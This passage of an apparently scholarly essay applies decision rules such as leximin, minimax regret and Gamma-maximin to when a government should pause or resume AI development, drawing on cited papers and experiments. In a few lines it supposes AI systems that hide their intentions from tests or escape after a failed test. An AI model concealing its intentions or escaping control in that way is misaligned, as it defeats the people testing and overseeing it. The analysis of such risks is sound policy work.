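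Leximin gives the same verdict as an expected-utility maximiser on any single list, so its violation of continuity can't show up there. But the maximiser's utilities depend on the number of states. With each grade up the scale, the penalty for an outcome falls to a fifth if there are four states and to a millionth if there are 999,999. No single set of utilities works for lists of every length, which is how leximin can still violate continuity.

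Gustafsson is careful about how much the argument proves. He calls it almost a money pump, because the trader may have to give something up. It rests on a separate principle, that a rational person won't pay a fixed price for a change that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary pumps. He also allows that an infinite difference in value between two outcomes might justify such behaviour. In a note, he discusses Stochastic Leximin, a version of the rule for gambles with known probabilities. It satisfies every axiom on his list except continuity, and he says, citing an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk, that nobody can pump it to a sure loss. (The printed definition prefers the gamble with the greater probability of the decisive bad outcome. It should surely say smaller.)

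All this looks like a preference that demands a large sacrifice, not like exploitation. Someone who makes the sacrifice to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction does remove it, and is much better off in one state. They also don't regret the choice later, so it gives no reason to doubt that a leximin government will keep to its plan. The size of the sacrifice is still a serious objection to the rule. It might be justified for extinction if extinction is infinitely worse than survival, but leximin is just as strict at every other grade. It ranks a guaranteed 8 above a plan that scores 9 in all but one of a million states and 7.9 in the last, and hardly anyone thinks the gap between 7.9 and 8 is infinite.

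### What a leximin government can reply

The redescription pump leaves the government worse off with nothing in return, so it needs an answer. One possible answer is that money pumps don't show irrationality. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates the claim that a trader can exploit certain preferences from the claim that those preferences are therefore irrational, and notes that both have been disputed. The second claim depends on something like Gustafsson's principle that preferences that would force a mistake in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. Someone who will never meet such a trader might reject that principle. A defender of leximin can add that Gustafsson's pumps hold the agent's preferences constant, while the redescription pump works only by changing the list those preferences depend on.

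The reply may answer the charge that the rule is irrational, but it won't reassure a company that has mothballed a data centre because of the government's terms. To reassure the company, the government can fix the partition when it adopts the plan and publish it with the scores. No money pump then works, but the partition may still be a bad one. Ahn and Ergin recall the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who put the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3. He counted three cases as equally likely (heads on the first toss, heads on the second, no heads) and overlooked that the first covers two outcomes. Someone who bet on his figures would never face a certain loss but would lose money on average.

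A fixed list also can't make room for real discoveries. The government could therefore let the list grow but refuse any trade prompted only by redescription. Before accepting an offer, officials would run the same merging check an outside observer would use to detect a needless split. In the pump, this check merges the two kinds of hidden danger into one and the two pandemics into one, and resuming wins every time.

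Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to turn down a good trade just to avoid being pumped, because by then the lost chance to keep the original holding for free is a sunk cost. The merging rule avoids this problem because it uses only the officials' current table and ignores what they could have had earlier. Somebody could still circumvent the rule by finding a test that distinguishes cyberattack from manipulation, but they would have to run a real test, and the government would learn something from the result.

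## Deciding how long to pause and when to stop extending

A government that keeps its list of states fixed still has to decide how many rounds of testing to pay for. The earlier examples made this easy, because the tests cost nothing in the states where they found danger, and the pause had only one or two reviews. Real tests take time and money, and somebody can always propose another round.

### What a test is worth

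Suppose a government that has already paused can resume now, run one more round of tests first, or never resume. The AI may be safe, it may be dangerous in a way the tests would reveal, or humanity may be doomed whatever the government does. Testing lowers the outcome by one step in each of the first two states. The last column gives the largest regret, explained below.

| Option | Safe | Dangerous | Doomed | Worst to best | Largest regret |
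|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume now | 10 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 10) | 4 |
| Test first | 9 | 3 | 0 | (0, 3, 9) | 1 |
| Never resume | 4 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4, 4) | 6 |

All three options tie at 0 under maximin. Leximin then compares the second-worst scores, which favors never resuming. Testing would expose the danger and let the government stop, but stopping after a test scores 3, while stopping now scores 4. Leximin gives that one-point difference priority over everything the government would gain if the AI turned out to be safe. If testing didn't lower the score, it would score (10, 4, 0), and the government would test.

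Leximin's verdict depends heavily on which state testing makes worse. If testing does not lower the score in the dangerous state, leximin favors it despite almost any loss in the safe state. Even scores of (5, 4, 0) beat never resuming. But if testing makes the dangerous state even slightly worse, no gain in the safe state can justify it. A small loss could also reverse the verdict in the four-state example, where the test-led plan beat stopping because both scored 4 under visible danger. If running the tests lowered the plan's score there to 3.9, and the government could stop without running them, stopping would win with (0, 4, 4, 4) against (0, 3.9, 8, 9).

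A government using leximin never has a reason to refuse a free test on a fixed list, because it can always ignore the result. A government using Gamma-maximin can have such a reason, and in the earlier example with two forecasts, it would pay to cancel the tests if it foresaw its own reversal.

Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak noticed a related problem in 1954. According to Klaus Nehring, they found that rules based only on the minimum and maximum often lead to gathering no information, while minimax regret does lead to gathering it. The three options above show why. Without the doomed state, never resuming has a worst score of 4, and any test that lowers the scores even slightly has a worst score below 4, so maximin rules it out. With the doomed state included, every option has a worst score of 0, so the Hurwicz rule compares only the best scores and favors resuming at once. The test mainly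 raises the score in the dangerous state, which is neither the best nor the worst.

Maximin favors running a test in some cases. If resuming scored (8, 0) and stopping scored (0, 4), a reliable test would raise the worst score from 0 to 4.

Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available option in each state, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Testing falls short by 1 in the safe state and by 1 in the dangerous state, so minimax regret chooses it by a wide margin. But the calculation subtracts scores, so it requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. The choice also depends on which options are available. Suppose we add an option that scores 10 if the AI is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The largest regret is then 7 for testing, 6 for never resuming and 10 for the other two options. Adding an option the government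 would not choose has changed its choice from testing to never resuming.

Minimax regret can also favour not pausing at all. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post, applies it to a country deciding whether to keep to a global pause or defect in secret. The worst regret from keeping to the pause comes if a rival defects and gains permanent control. The worst regret from defecting is a limited penalty, such as sanctions or strikes, so the rule favours defecting. One reader replied that the defector may lose too, because uncontrolled AI could defeat every country, and that this risk may fall as researchers learn more. The poster agreed that the prize would then be a gamble, but thought this made the case against a pause harder to answer. I think the reply weakens his argument more than he allows, because the argument depends on the prize being far larger than the penalty.

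Worst-case rules that use ranges of probability can recommend a lot of research or none. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), a chooser can bet on an urn with known odds, or pay to sample a second urn before betting on its colours. The less certain she is about the second urn, the longer she samples it, up to a point. Beyond that point, she takes the known bet without sampling. If stopping AI development for good is a government's equivalent of the known bet, more doubt about AI might first lengthen the government's research and then end it.

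### Rounds that always look worth having

Now suppose that testing is free and that in each six-month round researchers find more ways to limit the damage from faults the tests miss. Resuming after n rounds then scores 6 − 6/(n + 1) if the tests miss a danger and more than 6 in every other state. Never resuming scores 2 in every state.

| Rounds before resuming | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
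| Score under missed danger | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5 |

Every additional round of pausing raises the score, which approaches 6 but never reaches it, so no resumption date is best. The proof that leximin plans stay consistent starts from the top-ranked plan, which doesn't exist here.

A government that decides one round at a time will compare resuming now with resuming after one more round. It will always prefer to wait, so it will never resume, and its score will be 2. Resuming at any date after the first round would have been better. Checking for reversals would not reveal the problem, because the leximin ranking is consistent at every review. For example, it places five rounds above four at the outset and still does at the fourth review.

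The philosopher John Pollock described a case like this, in which an immortal man owns a bottle of wine that improves forever. He always does better by keeping it longer, but if he always does so, he never drinks it. Warren Quinn's self-torturer looks similar. He wears a device that delivers an electric current, and each week he may permanently turn it up by one setting for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he keeps accepting, and he ends up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start.

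Quinn's man has circular preferences, since he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. Leximin can't produce circular preferences, but officials could still end up with them by comparing each round only with the previous one and treating the extra harm as too small to record. After forty rounds, the unrecorded harm might be large. They can avoid this by scoring each history as a whole.

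With a limit of four rounds, there is again a best plan. Resuming after the fourth round scores 4.8, more than resuming earlier or never resuming. The government extends at the first three reviews and resumes at the fourth, as planned. But leximin gives no reason to set the limit at four instead of five or forty. The gains shrink from 3 in the first round to 0.3 in the fourth, but leximin can't take this into account because it uses only the order of scores. The limit has to come from something else, such as a budget or the term of a treaty, and when the fourth round ends, the government will wish it could have a fifth.

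Coarser scores can also end the pause. Suppose officials round each score under missed danger down to a whole number because they can't make finer distinctions. The scores for zero to five rounds become 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, then stay at 5. If delay makes the safe state slightly worse but it still scores above 5, leximin ends the pause after five rounds, whereas maximin ranks five rounds and fifty equally.

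Officials using coarse scores have to look more than one round ahead. After the second round, a third round alone would not improve the outcome under missed danger and would make the outcome in the safe state worse, so a government that looked only at the next round would resume. It would never reach the fifth round, which raises the worst score.

### When waiting makes another state worse

In most real cases, waiting does some harm, and this can determine when to resume without an arbitrary limit. Suppose the two possible states are missed danger and an outside catastrophe that only AI can avert. The first scores as before. The second scores 7 − n if the government resumes after n rounds, because each round delays AI's help. Never resuming scores 2 in the first state and 0 in the second.

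| Rounds before resuming | Missed danger | Outside catastrophe | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | (0, 7) |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | (3, 6) |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | (4, 5) |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | (4, 4.5) |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3 | (3, 4.8) |

Maximin ties a two-round pause with a three-round pause because the lowest value is 4 in both. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest values, and it chooses two rounds because 5 is more than 4.5. After the second round, a leximin government compares resuming, with (4, 5), to waiting one more round, with (4, 4.5), so it resumes as planned. A maximin government is still indifferent at that point, so it could plan to resume after two rounds and then extend the pause.

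Leximin keeps extending the pause while missed danger is clearly the worse state, and stops around the point where the outside catastrophe becomes worse. It compares how bad the two states are, not how quickly they change. If the outside catastrophe worsened by only half a step per round, the government would wait four rounds.

The number of rows can also change the length of the pause. If an analyst splits missed danger into two rows, two rounds give (4, 4, 5) and three give (4, 4.5, 4.5), so leximin chooses three and the pause lasts six months longer. Splitting the outside catastrophe instead leaves the answer at two rounds. This sensitivity comes from the tie at 4, which a small change to either score could remove.

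New evidence can also bring back the endless pause. If officials learn during the second round that the outside catastrophe is not coming, the only remaining risk is missed danger, and every further round looks worthwhile again. A plan that covers this finding needs to limit how many rounds can follow it.

So far, the tests have never ruled anything out. Suppose instead that some faults show up in the first round of tests, some in the second, and some never. If the tests find one, the government stops for good, which scores 4. The outside catastrophe now starts at 8 and worsens by one step per round.

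| State | Resume at once | Resume after one clean round | Resume after two | Resume after three | Never resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault the first round finds | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fault the second round finds | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fault no round finds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Outside catastrophe | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Worst to best | (0, 0, 0, 8) | (0, 0, 4, 7) | (0, 4, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 4, 5) | (0, 4, 4, 4) |

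Under leximin, the government plans to resume after two clean rounds. Two states then remain, and resuming gives (0, 6), another round gives (0, 5) and stopping gives (0, 4). The government resumes because a third round could not find anything new.

Someone who uses probabilities considers danger less likely after each clean result, but for a leximin user a clean result matters only if it removes a state from the list. The undetectable fault therefore carries the same weight for the leximin user after ten clean rounds as after two. The length of the pause depends heavily on which detectable faults the analyst lists. If the analyst adds a fault that only a third round would find, the leximin user waits for the third round.

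### A worst-case chooser who keeps testing

Worst-case reasoning with ranges of probability can produce the reversal that leximin avoids here. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies a person who must choose between two irreversible actions, where the better one depends on which of two states holds. She can pay to wait for evidence, which arrives at random and only in one of the states, so its arrival settles the question. The longer it fails to arrive, the more likely the other state becomes.

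The model fits a pause if the system is dangerous in one state, and in the other it is safe and the world needs it to avert a catastrophe. The evidence comes from tests that can expose a dangerous system's fault, and the actions are stopping for good and resuming. Someone with a single probability of danger would test until they had enough clean results, then resume.

The person in the model has a range of probabilities instead. She follows Gamma-maximin and updates every probability in the range as time passes. For some starting ranges, her worst case at first is the lowest probability of danger, because she worries about searching when there is nothing to find. She therefore plans to stop fairly soon. When the planned date arrives, her main worry is resuming with a dangerous system, so her worst case is now the highest probability of danger. At that probability, it is better to keep searching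 than to resume, so she extends the search.

This is close to the puzzle about the government that planned to restart after clean tests and then preferred to wait, even though no result was unexpected and no score changed. Leximin avoids the switch because it gives each state the same weight throughout.

Auster and colleagues also consider a sophisticated chooser, who predicts that she will search for too long and plans around it. She may stop at a random time around the moment when her worst case would switch, typically well before somebody with a single probability would stop. Randomizing protects her against both worries, though a government seems unlikely to end a pause at random. With a wider range of probabilities, she would search for longer late in the process, so she has more reason to stop early, and her stopping times vary more.

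If the range is wide enough, the expected search even gets longer as the state that produces evidence becomes less likely. Applied to a pause, this means a government would on average test for longer when the system was more likely to be safe. The result comes from a stylized two-state model, but the main pattern also appears when evidence arrives gradually instead of in a single discovery. A government that extends a pause after clean tests may be reasoning this way even if it calls its rule leximin.

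### Timing by expected life-years

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead uses expected value and counts only the interests of people who are already alive. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that if it succeeds, medicine could hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everybody, so it does for any x below about 97 per cent.

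Leximin gives the opposite answer. If the launch could go well or kill everyone, never launching gives people 40 years either way, while launching gives them 1,400 years or none. Leximin puts the worst outcome first, and 40 years is better than none, so it rules out launching however unlikely annihilation is. Neither answer seems a good guide on its own, because the first allows almost any risk and leximin's allows none.

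Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Waiting reduces the danger from AI, but he estimates that 170,000 people die of other causes each day. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because the system soon becomes safe in the first case and waiting achieves little in the second. In the endless pause above, leximin would require another round of waiting however little that round achieved.

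His model rarely recommends waiting forever, because every year of delay has a downside. He mentions an earlier model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to match the background risk. Binder's rule compares rates, whereas the leximin government with an outside catastrophe compared levels, so it would have ignored a shrinking rate of improvement until the other state became the worse one.

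Much of the paper concerns a pause after the full system exists but before anybody deploys it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. He assumes rapid progress for weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. Under many assumptions the best pause lasts a few months to a few years, and in many cases it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach this stage sooner.

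In another version, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk, which may be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. The system is tested each time safety work cuts the risk by a further fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A very dangerous system therefore fails repeatedly, but a system with a 10 per cent risk gives similar results to one with a 20 per cent risk. The solution is to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. The expected delay is usually under two years unless the initial risk was high. Bostrom adds that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on them.

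Some of his variations bring the model closer to leximin, but not very close. With moderate risk aversion, which makes people value the first extra years of life more than later ones, the best delays get longer. The ranking would become leximin's if risk aversion grew without limit, every state had equal probability, and every outcome included some remaining life.

Bostrom considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off and concludes that this favours launching earlier, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In its extreme form, this weighting becomes leximin applied to people instead of states of the world. It would then shorten the pause, whereas leximin applied to states tends to lengthen it. A government that says it cares most about the worst case should make clear whether it means the worst-off people or the worst states.

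Bostrom presents his results as background considerations and makes no policy recommendation. The results leave out future generations, whose loss is the main reason many people consider extinction far worse than any other outcome.

### Pauses that never end and pauses that come back

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium hardening into a permanent ban. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended operation of its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and that summer its parliament voted to close all its reactors. But biologists who agreed in 1974 to halt some recombinant DNA experiments resumed them after working out safety guidelines.

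Opponents of an open-ended pause think an AI pause would follow the German pattern. They argue that nobody can prove a system safe if it might be hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof, as PauseAI does, would extend the pause at every review. They also think governments might be afraid to restart at all, because a longer pause leads to a larger jump in capability when it ends.

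In leximin terms, the second argument means that resuming eventually gets worse as the pause goes on. Suppose that if a danger has been missed, resuming scores 0, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 after zero to five rounds. In every other state it scores more than 4, and never resuming always scores 2. Leximin recommends a plan to resume after two rounds. If negotiations delay that, it still recommends resuming after the third round. But by the fifth, resuming scores only 1 in the worst case, so leximin recommends a permanent ban, even though it never recommended the delay.

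Opponents add that a long pause would need strict enforcement in every country, and might need surveillance that did lasting damage to free institutions. Defenders answer that states would probably abandon the pause before accepting a global police state. Whether they would is a factual question that no decision rule can settle.

Defenders also reply that a government can pause more than once. A first pause could train inspectors, set a precedent and produce safer systems that help with the next round of research. Others think the public's willingness to pause is limited and should be saved for when AI can do more of the safety research. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. His assumption that research speeds up once the full system exists also supports pausing later.

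Leximin can compare these proposals if the table separates a danger already present in today's systems from one that will appear only in more capable ones. Suppose the government can pause AI for only a fixed total amount of time.

| Plan | Danger in today's systems | Danger only in later systems | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long pause now | 5 | 0 | (0, 5) |
| One long pause later | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) |
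| A short pause now and another later | 3 | 3 | (3, 3) |

Two short pauses win because they address both dangers. But if the first would achieve nothing, the two-pause plan scores (0, 3), and leximin prefers a single long pause but doesn't determine when it should happen. If the first pause makes the second more effective, two pauses score (3, 5) and win by more. The disagreement therefore depends on what a short pause would achieve now, which people who accept leximin can still dispute.

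A later pause also needs cooperation. A reader replying to *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* noted that the temptation to race returns as the world gets closer to building powerful AI safely, so countries would have to coordinate both the start and the end of a pause.

If officials expect to be able to pause again, they should include the second pause in the original decision tree. Otherwise they will evaluate resuming as if it were final, which makes it look more dangerous than it is, and leximin may lead them to extend the first pause for too long.

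## Choosing how far an earlier plan binds later decisions

Ordinary leximin never reverses itself on a fixed table. But the table may change between the decision to pause and the review, or the government may use a rule that reverses even on a fixed table. Officials can sometimes foresee a reversal, and they then have to decide before the pause starts what to do about a later choice they expect to disagree with.

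A small example uses distinct-outcome leximin, which lists each different outcome once. As in the earlier example with this rule, a failed test means a dangerous system has already escaped, so every plan then scores 0. Building now scores 3 if the system is safe, because nobody has prepared for it, and 0 if it is dangerous.

| Plan | Pass, system safe | Pass, system dangerous | Fail | Distinct outcomes at the outset |
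|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume after a pass | 9 | 0 | 0 | {0, 9} |
| Build now | 3 | 0 | 0 | {0, 3} |
| Pause, then extend after a pass | 5 | 2 | 0 | {0, 2, 5} |

All three plans can end in 0, so leximin ranks them by their second-worst outcomes. The government puts resuming first, building now second and extending last. After a pass, the fail state is no longer possible. Resuming can then lead to 0 or 9 and extending to 2 or 5, so the government prefers extending. Officials who work this out in advance know they will extend after a pass.

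### Three responses to a foreseen reversal

A naive chooser ignores the forecast. A government that chooses this way pauses, planning to resume after a pass, but then extends the pause and ends up with the plan it ranked last. Companies that kept staff and data centres ready for the restart are also worse off.

A sophisticated chooser treats resuming as unavailable. That leaves building now and extending, and because 3 is higher than 2, the government builds at once. It never breaks a plan, but it does worse than the naive government in two states and better in none. The naive government ends up extending, which scores 5 where building scores 3, 2 where building scores 0, and the same as building after a fail.

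The government could also seal the test results until after the restart. The fail state would then stay on the list of possible states, so officials would compare {0, 9} with {0, 2, 5} and resume as planned. A sophisticated government using this rule would give something up to keep the results sealed.

A resolute chooser follows its favourite plan, which is to pause and then resume. The drawback is that officials restart AI development at the review although they would by then rather wait. If the system is dangerous, restarting leads to extinction where waiting would have led to a 2. They restart because the original ranking included an extinction after a fail, even though they know by then that the fail didn't happen.

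That seems a poor reason, and the original ranking is at fault, since ordinary leximin would favour extending both before and after the tests. In other cases the later choice may be the mistake, for instance if new officials split hidden danger into several rows and then stop for good. Resoluteness means keeping the earlier ranking in either case, so its value depends on how good that ranking was.

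Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a medical rule with the same weakness. The rule chooses between two treatments by minimising the largest possible regret. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the first treatment and 99 of 100 on the second. The rule scores each treatment by subtracting half its number of patients from its number of recoveries. The first scores 50 and the second 49, so the rule recommends the first. Any prior belief that justified this choice would have to put the two recovery rates about 2 percentage points apart, but they differ by 44 points in the data. Lim and Park conclude that a decision-maker would not follow the rule after seeing such data unless something external forced them to.

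### Whether the past should count

The main argument against the resolute chooser comes from Peter Hammond's view that a choice should depend only on the outcomes still ahead. Suppose a second government reaches the same review with the same options and dangers ahead of it, but has never faced a fail. It extends. Hammond would ask why the resolute government should do anything else.

Mark Machina argues that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it has passed. Officials who keep counting the extinction they escaped will compare {0, 9} with {0, 2, 5} at the review and want to resume, so they need no willpower to do so. But they have to believe that a disaster that can no longer happen should affect what they do next.

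As Jaffray reports, the philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that a person's present and later selves can reach a cooperative arrangement. This doesn't require the later officials to count past dangers. In the pause case, the later officials benefit from being trustworthy. If the earlier officials couldn't have trusted them, the earlier officials would have built at once, and the best outcome available would have been 3 instead of 9. But by the review, the later officials have already had this benefit and can keep it even if they extend the pause. From then on, extending looks better to them than honouring the bargain.

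According to Bradley and Stefánsson, anyone who thinks naive choice is rational must deny that rationality requires dynamic consistency, and anyone who thinks resolute choice is rational must accept that the past can affect what it is rational to choose now. They say most decision theorists favor sophisticated choice.

Jaffray shows how badly sophistication can turn out. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone will toss a fair coin. The chooser can take a ticket now that pays 100, plus a small bonus, if the coin lands heads and the drawn ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow. Or she can wait for the toss and then bet 100 either on red or on the color that goes with the result, which is black after heads and yellow after tails. The black and yellow bets carry double the bonus.

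Her best plan is to wait and bet on black or yellow, since the coin makes her overall chance exactly one third. But she dislikes unknown odds, and once the coin has landed she would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one third. She foresees this and takes the ticket. Whatever ball comes out, she has one bonus less than if she had waited and bet as planned.

### A workable form of resolute choice

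Jaffray looks for arrangements that avoid such losses without asking the later self to obey every instruction. The least demanding is "justifiable choice", in which each self promises to take only options that belong to at least one undominated plan. The chooser deletes all other options from the tree and then plans in the sophisticated way on what remains.

In the pause case, this rules out building now, because both plans that begin with a pause dominate it. The government pauses, knowing and accepting that it will later extend the pause. The result is (5, 2, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0), and nobody has to act against their preference at the review.

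Justifiable choice prevents money pumps and payments to avoid information. But it does not always prevent a dominated plan, because choices that each belong to some undominated plan may not combine into one. Jaffray therefore adds a procedure that works back through the tree and keeps only continuations that fit together into one undominated plan. This may require a self to accept an option it likes much less than another. In a more realistic version, each self gives up at most a fixed amount of value, and the arrangement fails if no undominated plan stays within every self's limit.

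Leximin can use justifiable choice directly, since checking for dominance requires only the order of the scores. The limit on concessions is harder to adapt because leximin doesn't use amounts of value. A government could instead set a limit based on order, such as a promise to follow the plan whenever doing so leaves the worst remaining outcome no worse. In the pause case, resuming lowers the worst outcome after a pass from 2 to 0, so the promise would not require the government to resume.

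In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) defends the sophisticated chooser, calling the approach consistent planning, an idea he takes from the economist Robert Strotz. A consistent planner picks "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". In his example, an urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A safe ticket pays 1/2 on amber or blue and 1 on green. A second ticket also pays 1 on green but, if the ball isn't green, lets the holder bet 1 on amber or on blue.

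The chooser judges each plan by its lowest expected value. The second ticket with a bet on blue is worth 2/3, because blue and green balls together make up exactly two thirds of the urn. But after hearing that the ball isn't green, she can't rule out that the urn has no blue balls, so she bets on amber. With that bet, the second ticket is worth only 1/3 at the outset, so she takes the safe ticket, which is worth 1/2. She would give up as much as 1/6, the difference between 2/3 and 1/2, for a way to commit to blue in advance.

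Economists usually describe such a person as several selves playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi shows that this is unnecessary, because we can infer what she expects to choose later from how she ranks whole decision problems. If she would like blue to be the only later bet but sees no value in having it available alongside amber, she expects to choose amber. Similarly, a government that wants a restart date written into law but thinks the same date would be worthless as guidance expects to ignore a date that isn't binding. His analysis allows any decision rule and any way of revising beliefs, so it can cover leximin.

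### Choosing beliefs or rules that cannot reverse

A government can also try to prevent reversals by restricting what it believes or how it ranks plans. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that for a chooser who maximises the lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions, the set must be rectangular to prevent reversals. For a pause with one round of tests, each distribution gives a chance of a pass, a chance of safety given a pass and a chance of safety given a fail. The set must contain every combination of the values its distributions give for these three chances, even when the values come from different advisers.

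The earlier government, with one trusting and one suspicious forecast, planned to resume after either result, but then wanted to stop whichever result it got. Each forecast put the overall chance of safety at one half. Making the set rectangular adds a forecast that combines the suspicious figure after a pass with the trusting figure after a fail, so the chance of safety is 20 per cent either way. Resuming is worth −0.4 on that forecast, so the government plans from the start to stop, and the reversal disappears. The drawback is that the government now guards against a forecast that neither adviser made.

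Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend this widening. They separate the set of probabilities that the evidence supports from the set a cautious person acts on, which can be larger. In their example, an urn of 100 balls has as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on blue or yellow has exactly a one-half chance of winning. If someone reveals that the ball drawn is either red or blue, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. A person who knows that this news is coming can treat the bet as uncertain from the beginning. Ceron and Vergopoulos widen the set only as far as rectangularity requires.

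Critics of rectangularity object that it works only for the sequence of evidence it was designed for. Ceron and Vergopoulos quote Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who say that a sensible theory should still give guidance when the information structure changes slightly. A set of beliefs that is rectangular for a test with two results may not be rectangular for one with three, so a late change to the tests could bring the reversal back.

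Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, thinks that much of the supposed conflict comes from theorists imposing their own decision tree on the chooser. A plan covers only the contingencies that the chooser envisages. In his example, an investor knows that a new drug has a one-in-three chance of regular performance, but not how the remaining probability divides between good and bad performance. If she expects to hear only whether performance is bad, her later preferences can contradict her earlier one. If she thinks the company may also report nothing, she has to plan for that case too, and her earlier preference may match what she would want in it.

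Hill also proves that a dynamically consistent chooser who expects exactly one of a fixed list of results must have rectangular beliefs. If her beliefs are not rectangular, either she is inconsistent or she and the analyst have different trees in mind. For practical work, he advises that they settle on a tree they both understand.

This advice suits leximin well, since officials who agree on the tree in advance can later tell a reversal from a case the plan never covered. Rectangularity adds nothing to ordinary leximin, because on a fixed list leximin ranks plans as if every state had the same probability, and a set containing one distribution is always rectangular. Maximin corresponds to the set of all distributions, which is also rectangular. But Hill's theorem requires every envisaged test result to have a positive probability under every distribution, and some distributions in that set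 give a result zero probability. That is why maximin never reverses a strict preference but can turn a tie into a strict preference.

Distinct-outcome leximin uses no probabilities, so it has no set of them to widen. The nearest equivalent is to list each outcome once for every test result. In the pause case, resuming then has (0, 0, 9) and extending has (0, 2, 5), so the government plans to extend and does. This doesn't work in general, because the lists can differ in length, and the rule ranks the longer list higher if the two match until the shorter one runs out. Suppose resuming leads to 4 or 5 after a pass, extending leads to 4 for certain after a pass, and both lead to 9 after a fail. Extending wins before the test, with (4, 9) against (4, 5, 9), but resuming wins after a pass, with (4, 5) against (4).

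Lim and Park build consistency into the decision rule. Their decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible result, finds the worst case of each option after each result, and averages these worst cases, weighted by probability. The best option after each result is then part of the best overall plan. In the pause case, pausing and then extending is worth twice the probability of a pass, and the other two plans are worth 0. The government therefore pauses and extends if a pass has any chance of happening.

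This method doesn't need a probability for every state. Lim and Park count this as an advantage, since a regulator may have a good idea of how trials tend to turn out without being able to say how likely each underlying truth is. But the method does need probabilities for the test results, and it averages scores, so a leximin user can't adopt it unchanged. Only the first decision, between pausing and building now, uses those probabilities, since the best choice after each result doesn't depend on how likely that result was. On a fixed list, ordinary leximin can make the first decision without them.

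### What people do in experiments

Two laboratory studies tested whether people keep to their earlier choices when they get new information. Both used bets with partly unknown odds, so they are relevant to cautious choice in general, not leximin specifically.

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, showed 90 people in Mannheim a bucket of 30 balls, of which 10 were yellow and 20 were blue or green in unknown proportions. Each correct bet paid €4. The subjects chose between betting on "yellow or green" and "blue or green", and then between yellow and blue. They then answered both questions again, supposing they had learned that the drawn ball was not green. The analysis excluded the six subjects who had no confidence in at least one answer.

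Of the remaining 84 subjects, 46 (55 per cent) were ambiguity averse, meaning that they preferred bets with known odds. Only 32 per cent of all 84 made later choices that agreed with their earlier ones, while 77 per cent ignored outcomes that could no longer happen, as Hammond recommends. Of the 46 who were ambiguity averse, 35 ignored those outcomes and broke their earlier choice, while only 6 took them into account and kept to it. The published version, *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012), also reports that more subjects ignored such outcomes than kept to their choices, and that this pattern was stronger among the ambiguity averse.

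Because those subjects only imagined the news, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave theirs real information in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*. The experiment took place in Rotterdam, with 157 subjects and a €10 prize. A bag held 200 numbered cards. The odd cards included 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, and so did the even cards. Subjects bet on one colour for odd cards and one for even cards. Betting on blue for one and yellow for the other wins with exactly 67 cards, while betting on red for both wins with 66. The experimenters then revealed whether the winning card was odd or even, and the subjects chose again.

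This news removes the protection that the blue-and-yellow combination gave. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects who had chosen it, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their choice. Over the whole sample, 66 per cent were dynamically consistent, much higher than in Mannheim, but many of these had bet on red from the start. Excluding those who did, the figure falls to 39 per cent. Among the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47 per cent broke dynamic consistency and 26 per cent let the past influence them.

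People who dislike unknown odds thus tend to abandon their plans when the odds look different. The experiments can't show how often people are naive, sophisticated or resolute, though, because the Rotterdam subjects didn't know they would get a second choice and so couldn't plan for a later switch or resolve against it. Switching also cost them only about 5 cents, the difference in value between a 67-card bet and a 66-card one. A government that has announced its terms for a restart knows that a review is coming and has more to lose by breaking them, but the results still give little reason to rely on resolve alone.

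### When somebody else decides at the review

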